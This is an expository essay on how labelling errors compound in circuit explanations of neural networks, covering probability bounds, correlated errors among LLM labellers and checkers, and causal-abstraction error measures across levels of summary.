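The result depends on what counts as a label. In the 15 human-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison, the average graph had 6.6 supernodes containing 33.7 features. If p = 0.9, for example, there is about a 50% chance that every supernode label is right, but only about a 3% chance that every feature label is. Counting supernodes is fairer for most explanations, since the label "Texas" can usually still fit a group when one of its features is really about the American South. But someone who wants an explanation to look doubtful can always divide it into more labels, which lowers the calculated chance that they are all right.

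Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and reasoning, calls this kind of argument the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplied these to get about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method put his chance at 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Silver's calculation didn't account for the fact that passing the early stages was evidence that Trump would pass the later ones.

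Yudkowsky adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already took the earlier stages into account, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method being used before anyone called it a fallacy.

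Kaufman has a point, because the multiplication is valid with the right inputs. For three labels,

P(all right) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × P(L₃ given L₁ and L₂)

where Lₖ means that label k is right. The mistake is to use each label's probability on its own. If a labeller has described the first four components of a circuit correctly, the labeller probably understands the circuit, and the fifth label is more likely to be right than an average one.

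The second premise, that every label has the same p, causes little error if the labels differ only in difficulty. Suppose five labels are certain to be right and five are right 80% of the time. The average is still 0.9, and the ten-label story is right 33% of the time instead of 35%. The premise matters more if p falls as the story gets longer.

Sinha and colleagues found such a fall in accuracy in a simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as new words arrived. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

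To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reason at length before answering. The same could happen with labels, though nobody has tested it. The instructions for HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, include a list of the components it has already validated, so a mistake on the first component can influence the agent's work on all the others.

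### Errors that come together

Without independence, p and n determine only a range:

max(0, np − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ p

If each of five labels has a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is between 0.5 and 0.9. In 100 stories, each label would be wrong in ten. At least one label would be wrong in 50 stories if no two were ever wrong in the same story, but in only ten if all five were always wrong together.

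Labels written by the same language model are more likely to be wrong together. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe every feature from five example texts and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. If five examples are too few to show the context that a certain kind of feature needs, the model will make the same mistake for every feature of that kind. Its labels may also be much more accurate for some subjects than others.

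Suppose 80% of circuits are familiar to the labeller, who labels 98% of them correctly. The other 20% are unfamiliar, and the labeller gets only 58% of those right. Overall, 90% of labels are still right.

| Number of labels | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Clustered errors (illustration) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
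| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Clustering makes completely correct stories more common, so pⁿ is too low here, but it also means that the wrong stories contain more errors. A ten-label story about an unfamiliar circuit has about four wrong labels, and if they all come from one misunderstanding, they may be consistent with each other.

Clustering also makes spot checks more informative. If a tester picks one label and finds it wrong, there is an 84% chance that the circuit is unfamiliar. The chance that any other label in the story is right then falls from 90% to 64%. If errors were independent, it would stay at 90%.

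### Two routes and harmless mistakes

The fourth premise, that one wrong label makes the story false, is too strict for some uses. Suppose an account describes two separate routes to the answer, each with three labels that are right 90% of the time. The account gets a given route completely right with probability 0.9³, or 0.73. If errors are independent, the chance that it gets at least one route right is

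1 − (1 − 0.73)² ≈ 0.93

The chance that all six labels are right is 0.53, so the account may be false as a full description. It very probably describes at least one real route by which the network reaches the answer, but a reader won't know which one.

Routes often share a step, which reduces the benefit of having more than one. If both routes in this illustration end at the same "say Austin" group, the chance that at least one is right falls to 0.87, because an error in the shared label makes both wrong.

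Other errors don't change any prediction the reader will make. L16H1, a head in Llama's addition circuit, matters only when two other heads are missing. If someone labelled it "does nothing", every prediction about removing a single head would still be correct, and only a test that removed all three would reveal the mistake.

If a share h of wrong labels is harmless for the intended use, the p in the formula becomes p + h(1 − p). For example, if p = 0.9 and h = 0.5, the new value is 0.95, and the chance that a ten-label explanation is right rises from 35% to 60%. This adjustment is valid only if p counted harmless errors as errors. If the tester already counted labels as right when they were good enough for the explanation, the adjustment would allow for harmless errors twice.

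### Why a coherent story is weak evidence

People tend to trust an explanation more when its parts fit together. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Olsson, 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews philosophers' work on when such trust is reasonable. The standard example comes from C. I. Lewis, who imagined several unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Their agreement makes the story very probable, because false witnesses could have told many different stories and would be unlikely to choose the same one by chance.

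Lewis thought each witness also needed at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour argued that independent agreement was enough. A proof by Olsson supports Lewis, at least on the usual definitions. If each report on its own leaves the probability of the story unchanged, and the witnesses don't influence each other, then the reports together leave it unchanged too. Agreement can therefore strengthen the evidence only if at least one report already provides some on its own.

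Labels usually have some credibility of their own, but they often aren't independent. In the method Patel and colleagues used, GPT-5 mini describes individual features without seeing the prompt, but it sees the prompt and the network's three most likely next words when it groups the features and names the supernodes. Its instructions also tell it to choose groups that suit the prompt. For the Dallas question, for example, it might merge the surrounding Southern states into one group but keep Texas separate. These instructions are sensible for writing a readable account, but they also mean that the account would probably look coherent even if some labels were wrong.

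A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a ten-label story has a 35% chance of being completely right, and that a completely right story looks coherent 95% of the time. If different people labelled the components without seeing the prompt or each other's labels, a story with errors might look coherent only 20% of the time. Finding that the story is coherent would then raise the chance that it's right to

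(0.35 × 0.95) / (0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.20) ≈ 0.72

But if one labeller wrote all the labels while looking at the prompt and the answer, a story with errors might look coherent 85% of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.38, hardly more than the original 0.35.

Plausible labels are also easy to produce. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from networks with random weights can get scores that look meaningful. Some of the labels for those features may be true, since a feature in a random network can still respond to a particular word. The paper concludes only that good average scores don't show that a network computes anything interesting, but this still makes a list of plausible labels poor evidence for a mechanism.

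### What testing buys

Testing each label separately helps much more than checking whether the story hangs together. As an illustration, suppose labels are right 80% of the time, and a test passes 90% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. The chance that a label is right if it passes is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

If errors are independent, the chance that all ten labels in a chain are correct is 11% when none have been tested and 58% when all have passed testing.

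Testing also rejects about a quarter of all labels, including some that are right, so all ten labels in a story pass at the first attempt only about 6% of the time. Otherwise, the writer has to replace the labels that failed and test again. This is safe if each new label is as likely to be right as the first one was, but for some components the labeller may never think of the right description. If a labeller proposes three wrong labels for such a component, and each has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 49%. HyVE allows three attempts per component, so a pass is the weakest evidence for the components that are hardest to label.

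Measured gains have been smaller than in this illustration. HyVE's validation stage raised the description scores of Claude and Gemini by less than 0.1, and many of its tests crashed or were incomplete.

A test can also be unable to detect a certain kind of error. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked for this by planting errors in the labels of single units. To imitate labels that are too narrow, they randomly deleted half of the list of inputs that fit the right label. To imitate labels that are too broad, they added inputs that didn't fit the label.

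A reliable score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 scores, and only 5 passed both checks, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed, however, when the inputs were a mix of the strongest activations and random ones, as in the original simulation score.

If half of the wrong labels in the earlier illustration are too broad, and the test passes all of those, it passes 60% of wrong labels overall instead of 20%. The chance that a passed label is right then falls from 95% to 86%, and the chance that all ten labels in a chain are right falls from 58% to 21%.

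### A second test and a second model

A second independent test with the same pass rates would raise the figure for one label to 98.8% and for ten labels to 88%. It is tempting to use another language model as the second test. But if two models tend to accept the same wrong labels, the second adds less than it seems to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

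f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)) √(f₂(1 − f₂))

where f₁ and f₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests of 15 open models on true-or-false claims, the average correlation between the models' written verdicts was 0.25. In the illustration, each test accepts 20% of wrong labels, so two independent tests would both accept 4%. A correlation of 0.25 doubles this to 8%. If the tests still make independent mistakes about right labels, the chance that all ten labels are right is then 78% instead of 88%.

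Choosing a checker from another developer may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read verdicts from the models' activations. With one type of classifier, using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each checker's accuracy also matters, and a checker from a different family can be less accurate.

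*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also have more correlated errors. Adding judges doesn't easily solve this. One study cited by Gorbett and colleagues estimates that a panel of nine leading models gives only about as much independent information as two votes. Intervening on the network seems a better second test than getting another opinion about the same texts, because it can fail for different reasons.

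A tester can detect some shared errors without an answer key by giving two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "this group is more active on Dallas than on Oakland" and "this group is not more active on Dallas than on Oakland". If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test doesn't detect the error.

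### Which labels to test first

When there isn't time to test every label, the most doubtful ones are usually the place to start. For example, if a story has nine labels that are each right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, the whole story has a 38% chance of being right. That chance rises to 55% if the doubtful label passes the test from the earlier illustration, but only to 39% if one of the others passes instead.

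A label that several routes share is also worth testing early. In the illustration where both routes end at "say Austin", all the labels are equally likely to be wrong. The chance that at least one route is right rises from 87% to 94% if "say Austin" passes its test, but only to 88% if any other label does.

If errors come in clusters, a tester can learn more by testing different kinds of label than by testing several similar ones. For the Dallas account, the tester might check one label about what activates a group, such as "Texas", and one about what a group promotes, such as "say Austin". If a label fails, that is a reason to check others of the same kind. Labels that the labeller wrote first and then relied on are also worth testing early, because an error in one may have led to errors in others.

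Finally, the order depends on what the account is for. If a reader wants to know whether the model works out the state on its way to the answer, "Texas" has to come first, even if its label seems fairly likely to be right.

### An experiment with planted errors

No published study seems to have measured how often circuit explanations of different lengths are right. Khan and colleagues come closest, but their circuits average 1.94 components and they don't break their scores down by circuit size. It is therefore unknown whether real explanations get worse as fast as pⁿ predicts as they get longer.

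Experimenters could use models with known mechanisms to test whether labelling errors cluster in the same explanations. In the first part of the experiment, which needs no planted errors, a labelling model would explain circuits with 2, 5, 10 and 20 components. For each circuit length n, the experimenters would compare the share of completely correct explanations with pⁿ, where p is the share of single labels that are right at that length. A share higher than pⁿ would suggest that errors cluster. Circuits of every length should use the same mix of operations, because otherwise the longer ones might contain harder components.

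The second part would measure how much damage wrong labels do:

1. Start with an account in which every label is right according to the program.
2. Replace none, one, two or more of the labels with wrong ones. Some should be too broad, some too narrow, and some should describe the wrong effect.
3. In some accounts, scatter the errors at random. In others, choose them so that they fit together into a plausible false story.
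4. Reword some right labels without changing their meaning, so that readers can't spot the planted errors by their style.
5. Have readers use each account to predict the results of interventions chosen in advance, and to mark any labels that they think are wrong.

The readers' predictions would show which errors are harmless. If readers miss far more errors in the plausible false stories than in the scattered versions, that would be direct evidence that coherence misleads them.

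A third part could borrow the method that Sinha and colleagues used for running totals. HyVE's instructions already have a place for earlier results, so experimenters could insert a chosen share of wrong labels there and measure how often the agent labels the next component correctly. If accuracy falls as the share rises, the agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely, and hiding the earlier labels might give better results than showing them.

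By Hoeffding's inequality, a modest sample of 82 explanations at each length would give a margin of 0.15. That is just enough to tell 35% from 65%, the shares of ten-label chains that are entirely right with independent errors and with the clustered errors in the illustration. Building the networks is harder, because InterpBench has few long circuits and adding new programs to it often fails.

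## How prediction errors grow across steps and levels of summary

The pⁿ calculation treats each label as either right or wrong. But many labels are only roughly right, so a reader who relies on them makes predictions that are somewhat off. The important quantity is then the size of the prediction error at the end of the explanation.

Errors can build up as a reader follows the network step by step, because each prediction is the input to the next. For example, the reader might predict "Texas" from the city and then "say Austin" from "Texas". Errors can also build up when someone summarises a summary. Researchers turn a network into a graph of features, merge the features into supernodes, and turn the supernodes into a story, and each stage can add an error.

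### From one step to the next

Let xₖ be the network's actual state after step k, and yₖ the state that the explanation predicts. The network computes xₖ = fₖ(xₖ₋₁), and the explanation predicts yₖ = gₖ(yₖ₋₁). The difference between them has two parts:

yₖ − xₖ = [gₖ(xₖ₋₁) − fₖ(xₖ₋₁)] + [gₖ(yₖ₋₁) − gₖ(xₖ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the new error, which the explanation's rule makes even with the correct input. Call its largest possible size dₖ. The second bracket is the old error after it has passed through the rule. If the rule can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most Lₖ, its sensitivity, then the total error eₖ satisfies

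eₖ ≤ dₖ + Lₖeₖ₋₁

Suppose an explanation predicts the activity of four groups in turn. Their activity is usually around 1, and each step adds a new error of at most 0.1.

| Step | Largest error, sensitivity 0.5 | Largest error, sensitivity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175 | 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.175 ≈ 0.19 | 0.1 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.5 |

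With a sensitivity of 0.5, errors from earlier steps shrink, and the total never exceeds 0.2, however long the chain. With a sensitivity of exactly 1, the errors add up, reaching 0.4 after four steps. With a sensitivity of 2, the possible error is larger than the activity itself after four steps and about 102 after ten.

The sensitivity also determines which label to improve first. Halving the new error at the first step lowers the upper limit on the final error from 1.5 to 1.1 when the sensitivity is 2, but hardly changes it when the sensitivity is 0.5, where improving the last step helps much more. The real final error may be smaller than these limits because errors may partly cancel.

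One rule can shrink some errors and magnify others. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ten-unit network to square numbers, and its answers were off by up to 0.27 even within the training range. Suppose a second step squares the result exactly. An error of 0.27 in the value 3 then grows to about 1.69, because 3.27² is about 10.69, while 3² is 9. The same error in the value 0.3 shrinks to about 0.23.

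Choosing the likeliest word can remove an error. If every word's score is off by at most e, and "Austin" leads by more than 2e, the predicted answer is still "Austin". With a smaller lead, an error within that limit could change the answer to "Houston". Rough labels may therefore be good enough on prompts where the network is confident, but fail where the top scores are close.

There is some evidence that small errors matter in language models. For example, the mismatch in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model grew with every layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who removed the part of the activations that their features failed to reproduce. Removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing it from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

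The recursion is harder to turn into a guarantee because dₖ and Lₖ are maximums over all the inputs the explanation covers, and testers usually measure averages. Ladner and Althoff point out that earlier work evaluated interpretable replacement networks only by experiment, without a worst-case guarantee. The recursion also assumes that each step depends only on the state before it. In a transformer, later layers can read anything still in the residual stream, so a state that consists only of the Texas group is usually incomplete.

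### A summary of a summary

It seems reasonable that two nearly exact summaries should combine into one that is still fairly accurate. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show that this depends on how someone measures the error. A natural choice is KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the more detailed model's prediction, Q is the summary's, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

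Their counterexample is a room with two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, and the temperature also runs from 1 to 100. In the full model, the temperature is nearly always 1 unless the first air conditioner is at 100, and high temperatures are most likely when both are. The first summary ignores the second air conditioner, and the second summary ignores both. The table shows what each version predicts when someone sets both to 100, calculated from the example's formulas. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01% where the table has 1.2%, but their formulas give the larger number.)

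| Temperature | Full model | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 39% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 4 or higher | 17% | 3.5% | 0.035% |

The KL divergence is 0.22 between the full model and the first summary, and 0.39 between the two summaries. These add up to 0.61, but the divergence between the full model and the second summary is 1.52.

This happens because KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability in the more detailed model. The second summary gives temperatures of 4 or more about a hundredth of the probability that the first summary does. The first summary gives them only 3.5%, so this mistake adds about 0.16 to the divergence between the two summaries. When the second summary is compared with the full model, which gives these temperatures 17%, the same factor of a hundred adds about 0.77.

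Something similar could happen with a circuit. If a supernode diagram understates how often a shortcut operates, a story that leaves out the shortcut will look nearly exact to anyone who compares it only with the diagram. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the combined divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the two separate divergences are arbitrarily small.

Their own measure uses the Jensen–Shannon distance:

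distance(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

where M is the average of P and Q. Imagine that a coin toss decides whether an observer sees an outcome from the detailed model or from the summary. The distance is large if the outcome reveals a lot about how the coin landed. The error of a summary is the largest distance under any intervention on its variables. For the air conditioners, the two separate errors are 0.2 and 0.22 and the combined error is 0.37, which is below their sum of 0.42. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the combined error can never exceed the sum.

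The proof uses two properties of the distance. The distance from P to R is never more than the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R, and processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. The second property means that the sensitivity is at most 1. Other measures can lack this property. For example, if a measure depends on how far apart the values are, a translation that doubles the gaps between them also doubles the error.

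In a network without randomness, the measure behind this guarantee gives the maximum error to a prediction that is off by even a tiny amount, because two slightly different activations are perfectly distinguishable. The measure becomes useful only once the explanation sorts activations into a few values, such as "Texas" and "California".

### When average errors add up

A tester who samples interventions usually reports an average instead of the largest error. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, define the causal abstraction error (CAE) as such an average:

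CAE = E[D(H(ν), τ(L(μ)))]

Here H(ν) is the explanation's prediction for an intervention ν, and L(μ) is the network's result after the matching intervention μ. The map τ translates that result into the explanation's terms, and D measures the difference between the prediction and the translated result. The tester also disturbs parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, since doing so should have no effect.

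If D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any event, then

CAE(network, story) ≤ CAE(network, diagram) + CAE(diagram, story)

The bound holds only if the interventions match across levels. The interventions used to test the story, once translated into interventions on the diagram, must be the ones used to test the diagram, in the same proportions. This must also hold between the diagram and the level below it.

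For example, suppose a tester compares a diagram with the network using 98 ablations and 2 swaps of the state. The diagram is right about every ablation and wrong about both swaps, so its average error is 0.02. Someone else compares the story with the diagram using only swaps and finds an error of 0.03. The two errors add up to 0.05. But if the diagram is wrong about every swap, the story is wrong about at least 97% of them, because it gives the same wrong answer as the diagram that often. Rischel and Weichwald's bound avoids this problem by using the largest error over all interventions, but a single bad intervention can then determine the score.

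*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) proves a similar bound for four related measures. As with IIA, an empty explanation can get a perfect score on one of them. Reducing a model of smoking and lung cancer to a single variable that never changes gives an error of 0 on this measure, while a more informative simplification gives an error of about 0.385.

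### Which scores detect a wrong explanation

Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty scores on ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known. The systems include a gas of 128 particles explained by the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor from the 1970s and a small transformer compiled with Tracr. They also made wrong explanations for each system, for instance by reversing a rule. To count as good, a score had to be at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a wrong one.

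Scores that only compare outputs, or only check what information is present, often missed the wrong versions. Scores based on causal abstraction separated the two kinds best. Méloux and colleagues then built six small tests with errors that are hard to see without the right intervention:

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE, ignoring omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted resource affects the result | missed | missed | found |
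| Two omitted parts form a backup route | missed | missed | found |
| The middle value is wrong, but a later rule compensates | missed | found | found |
| A step has no real effect on the output | found | found | found |
| A rule is wrong for a value that never occurs naturally | found | found | found |
| A step that matters is described as a side effect | missed | found | found |

The third test uses simple arithmetic. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The false explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3, so both give z = 2x + 3. If the base input is 6 and the donor input is 9, the interchange test copies m from the donor, which changes the system's output from 15 to 21. The false explanation also predicts 21, so it passes, because the test never compares the values of m themselves. CAE detects the error because the tester can set m to a stated value. At m = 12, the system outputs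 15, but the false explanation predicts 11.

The last two results for IIA are surprising. A standard interchange test copies only values that occur naturally, so it should miss the fifth error. But it should find the sixth, because swapping the middle value changes an output that should stay the same according to the explanation. Other versions of IIA may therefore do better or worse than this one.

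About 30 interventions were enough to separate right and wrong explanations of most systems. However, the researchers compared 100 repeated scores for each explanation, so a tester with a single score may need more. Rare errors also take longer to find. In one experiment, the explanation of a sorting transformer was wrong only when the first token was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ sequences of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ. If an explanation is wrong on a share p of interventions, a tester needs about 3/p interventions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 if p is 1%.

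The researchers designed the six tests to expose failures that causal abstraction is meant to catch, so their own score's good results are unsurprising. In most of the ten larger systems, the explanation left out no parts that the tester could disturb, so the evidence for testing omitted parts comes mainly from the small tests. CAE also takes the alignment as given, so an alignment flexible enough to carry out the algorithm by itself could still pass.

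### What a written explanation leaves undefined

These theorems don't apply to a sentence like "the Texas features lead the model to say Austin", because they require variables with defined values, a measure of error and a set of interventions. Written explanations usually have none of these. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can objectively verify, compare or combine such explanations without a formal framework.

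The interventions need the most care because one change in a story can correspond to many changes in the network. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of total cholesterol, which combines two kinds, LDL and HDL. Lowering total cholesterol may have a predictable effect if doctors use only a few similar diets, but if any diet is allowed, the effect depends on which kind changes. "Switching the state to California" is ambiguous in the same way because many patterns of activation count as California, so the writer has to say which patterns a tester may use.

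Suppose a tester measures average errors of 0.10 between the network and its feature graph, 0.06 between the graph and the supernodes, and 0.05 between the supernodes and the story, all on matching swaps of the state. The story's probabilities then differ from the network's by at most 0.21 on average, the sum of the three errors. If the story gives the new capital an average probability of 90%, the network must give it at least 69% on average. A tester who can run the network could measure the total error directly, so the bound is more useful when somebody rewrites a diagram that others have already tested.

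### Testing the steps and testing the whole

Perfect results on single steps don't guarantee that the whole chain is right. Zennaro and colleagues prove this with a model in which X affects Z both directly and through Y, but the explanation includes only the route through Y.

Suppose a lamp is on only when two switches are in the same position, and the second switch automatically follows the first. The first step of an explanation correctly describes how the second switch follows the first. The next step describes how the second switch affects the lamp. To test it, someone sets the second switch by hand while the first is in a random position. The lamp is on half the time whatever the second switch's position, as the explanation predicts. Both steps pass with no error, but together they predict that the lamp will be on half the time when someone moves the first switch. In fact, it will always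 be on. The direct paths from Dallas to Austin could cause the same kind of mistake.

Zennaro and colleagues also show that an explanation can be right about each of two causes separately but wrong when both change at once. This is a reason to test the Dallas account by swapping the state and the request together, even if each swap works alone.

An end-to-end test can miss errors that a step test finds. The wrong middle value in the arithmetic example doesn't show in the output, and two wrong summaries can cancel and leave a correct prediction. Errors that shrink at each step are also hard to detect at the end. In the four-step example with a sensitivity of 0.5, an error of 0.1 at the first step adds at most 0.0125 to the error at the last. Even an error that small matters to a reader who wants to know whether the network represents Texas, though not to one who only wants the answer.

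Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter standard that rules out some of these cases. Ordinary causal abstraction requires the explanation and the network to give the same results under interventions. Their mechanism-level version also requires each rule in the explanation to match a definite part of the network's computation. They don't say how often realistic explanations would meet this standard.

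Testing a step in isolation can also change the step, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion, so the measured error may differ from the error the step makes in a normal run.

For predictions about a normal run, a tester can avoid this by making two sets of predictions without intervening on the network. In the first, the reader predicts each group's activity from the true activity of the groups before it, which measures the new error at each step. In the second, the reader starts from the prompt and uses only earlier predictions, which measures the total error. If the first set is accurate and the second gets steadily worse, the rules are magnifying small errors, and improving the earliest labels will probably help most. If the first set fails at one step, that step's label or rule is the first thing to check.
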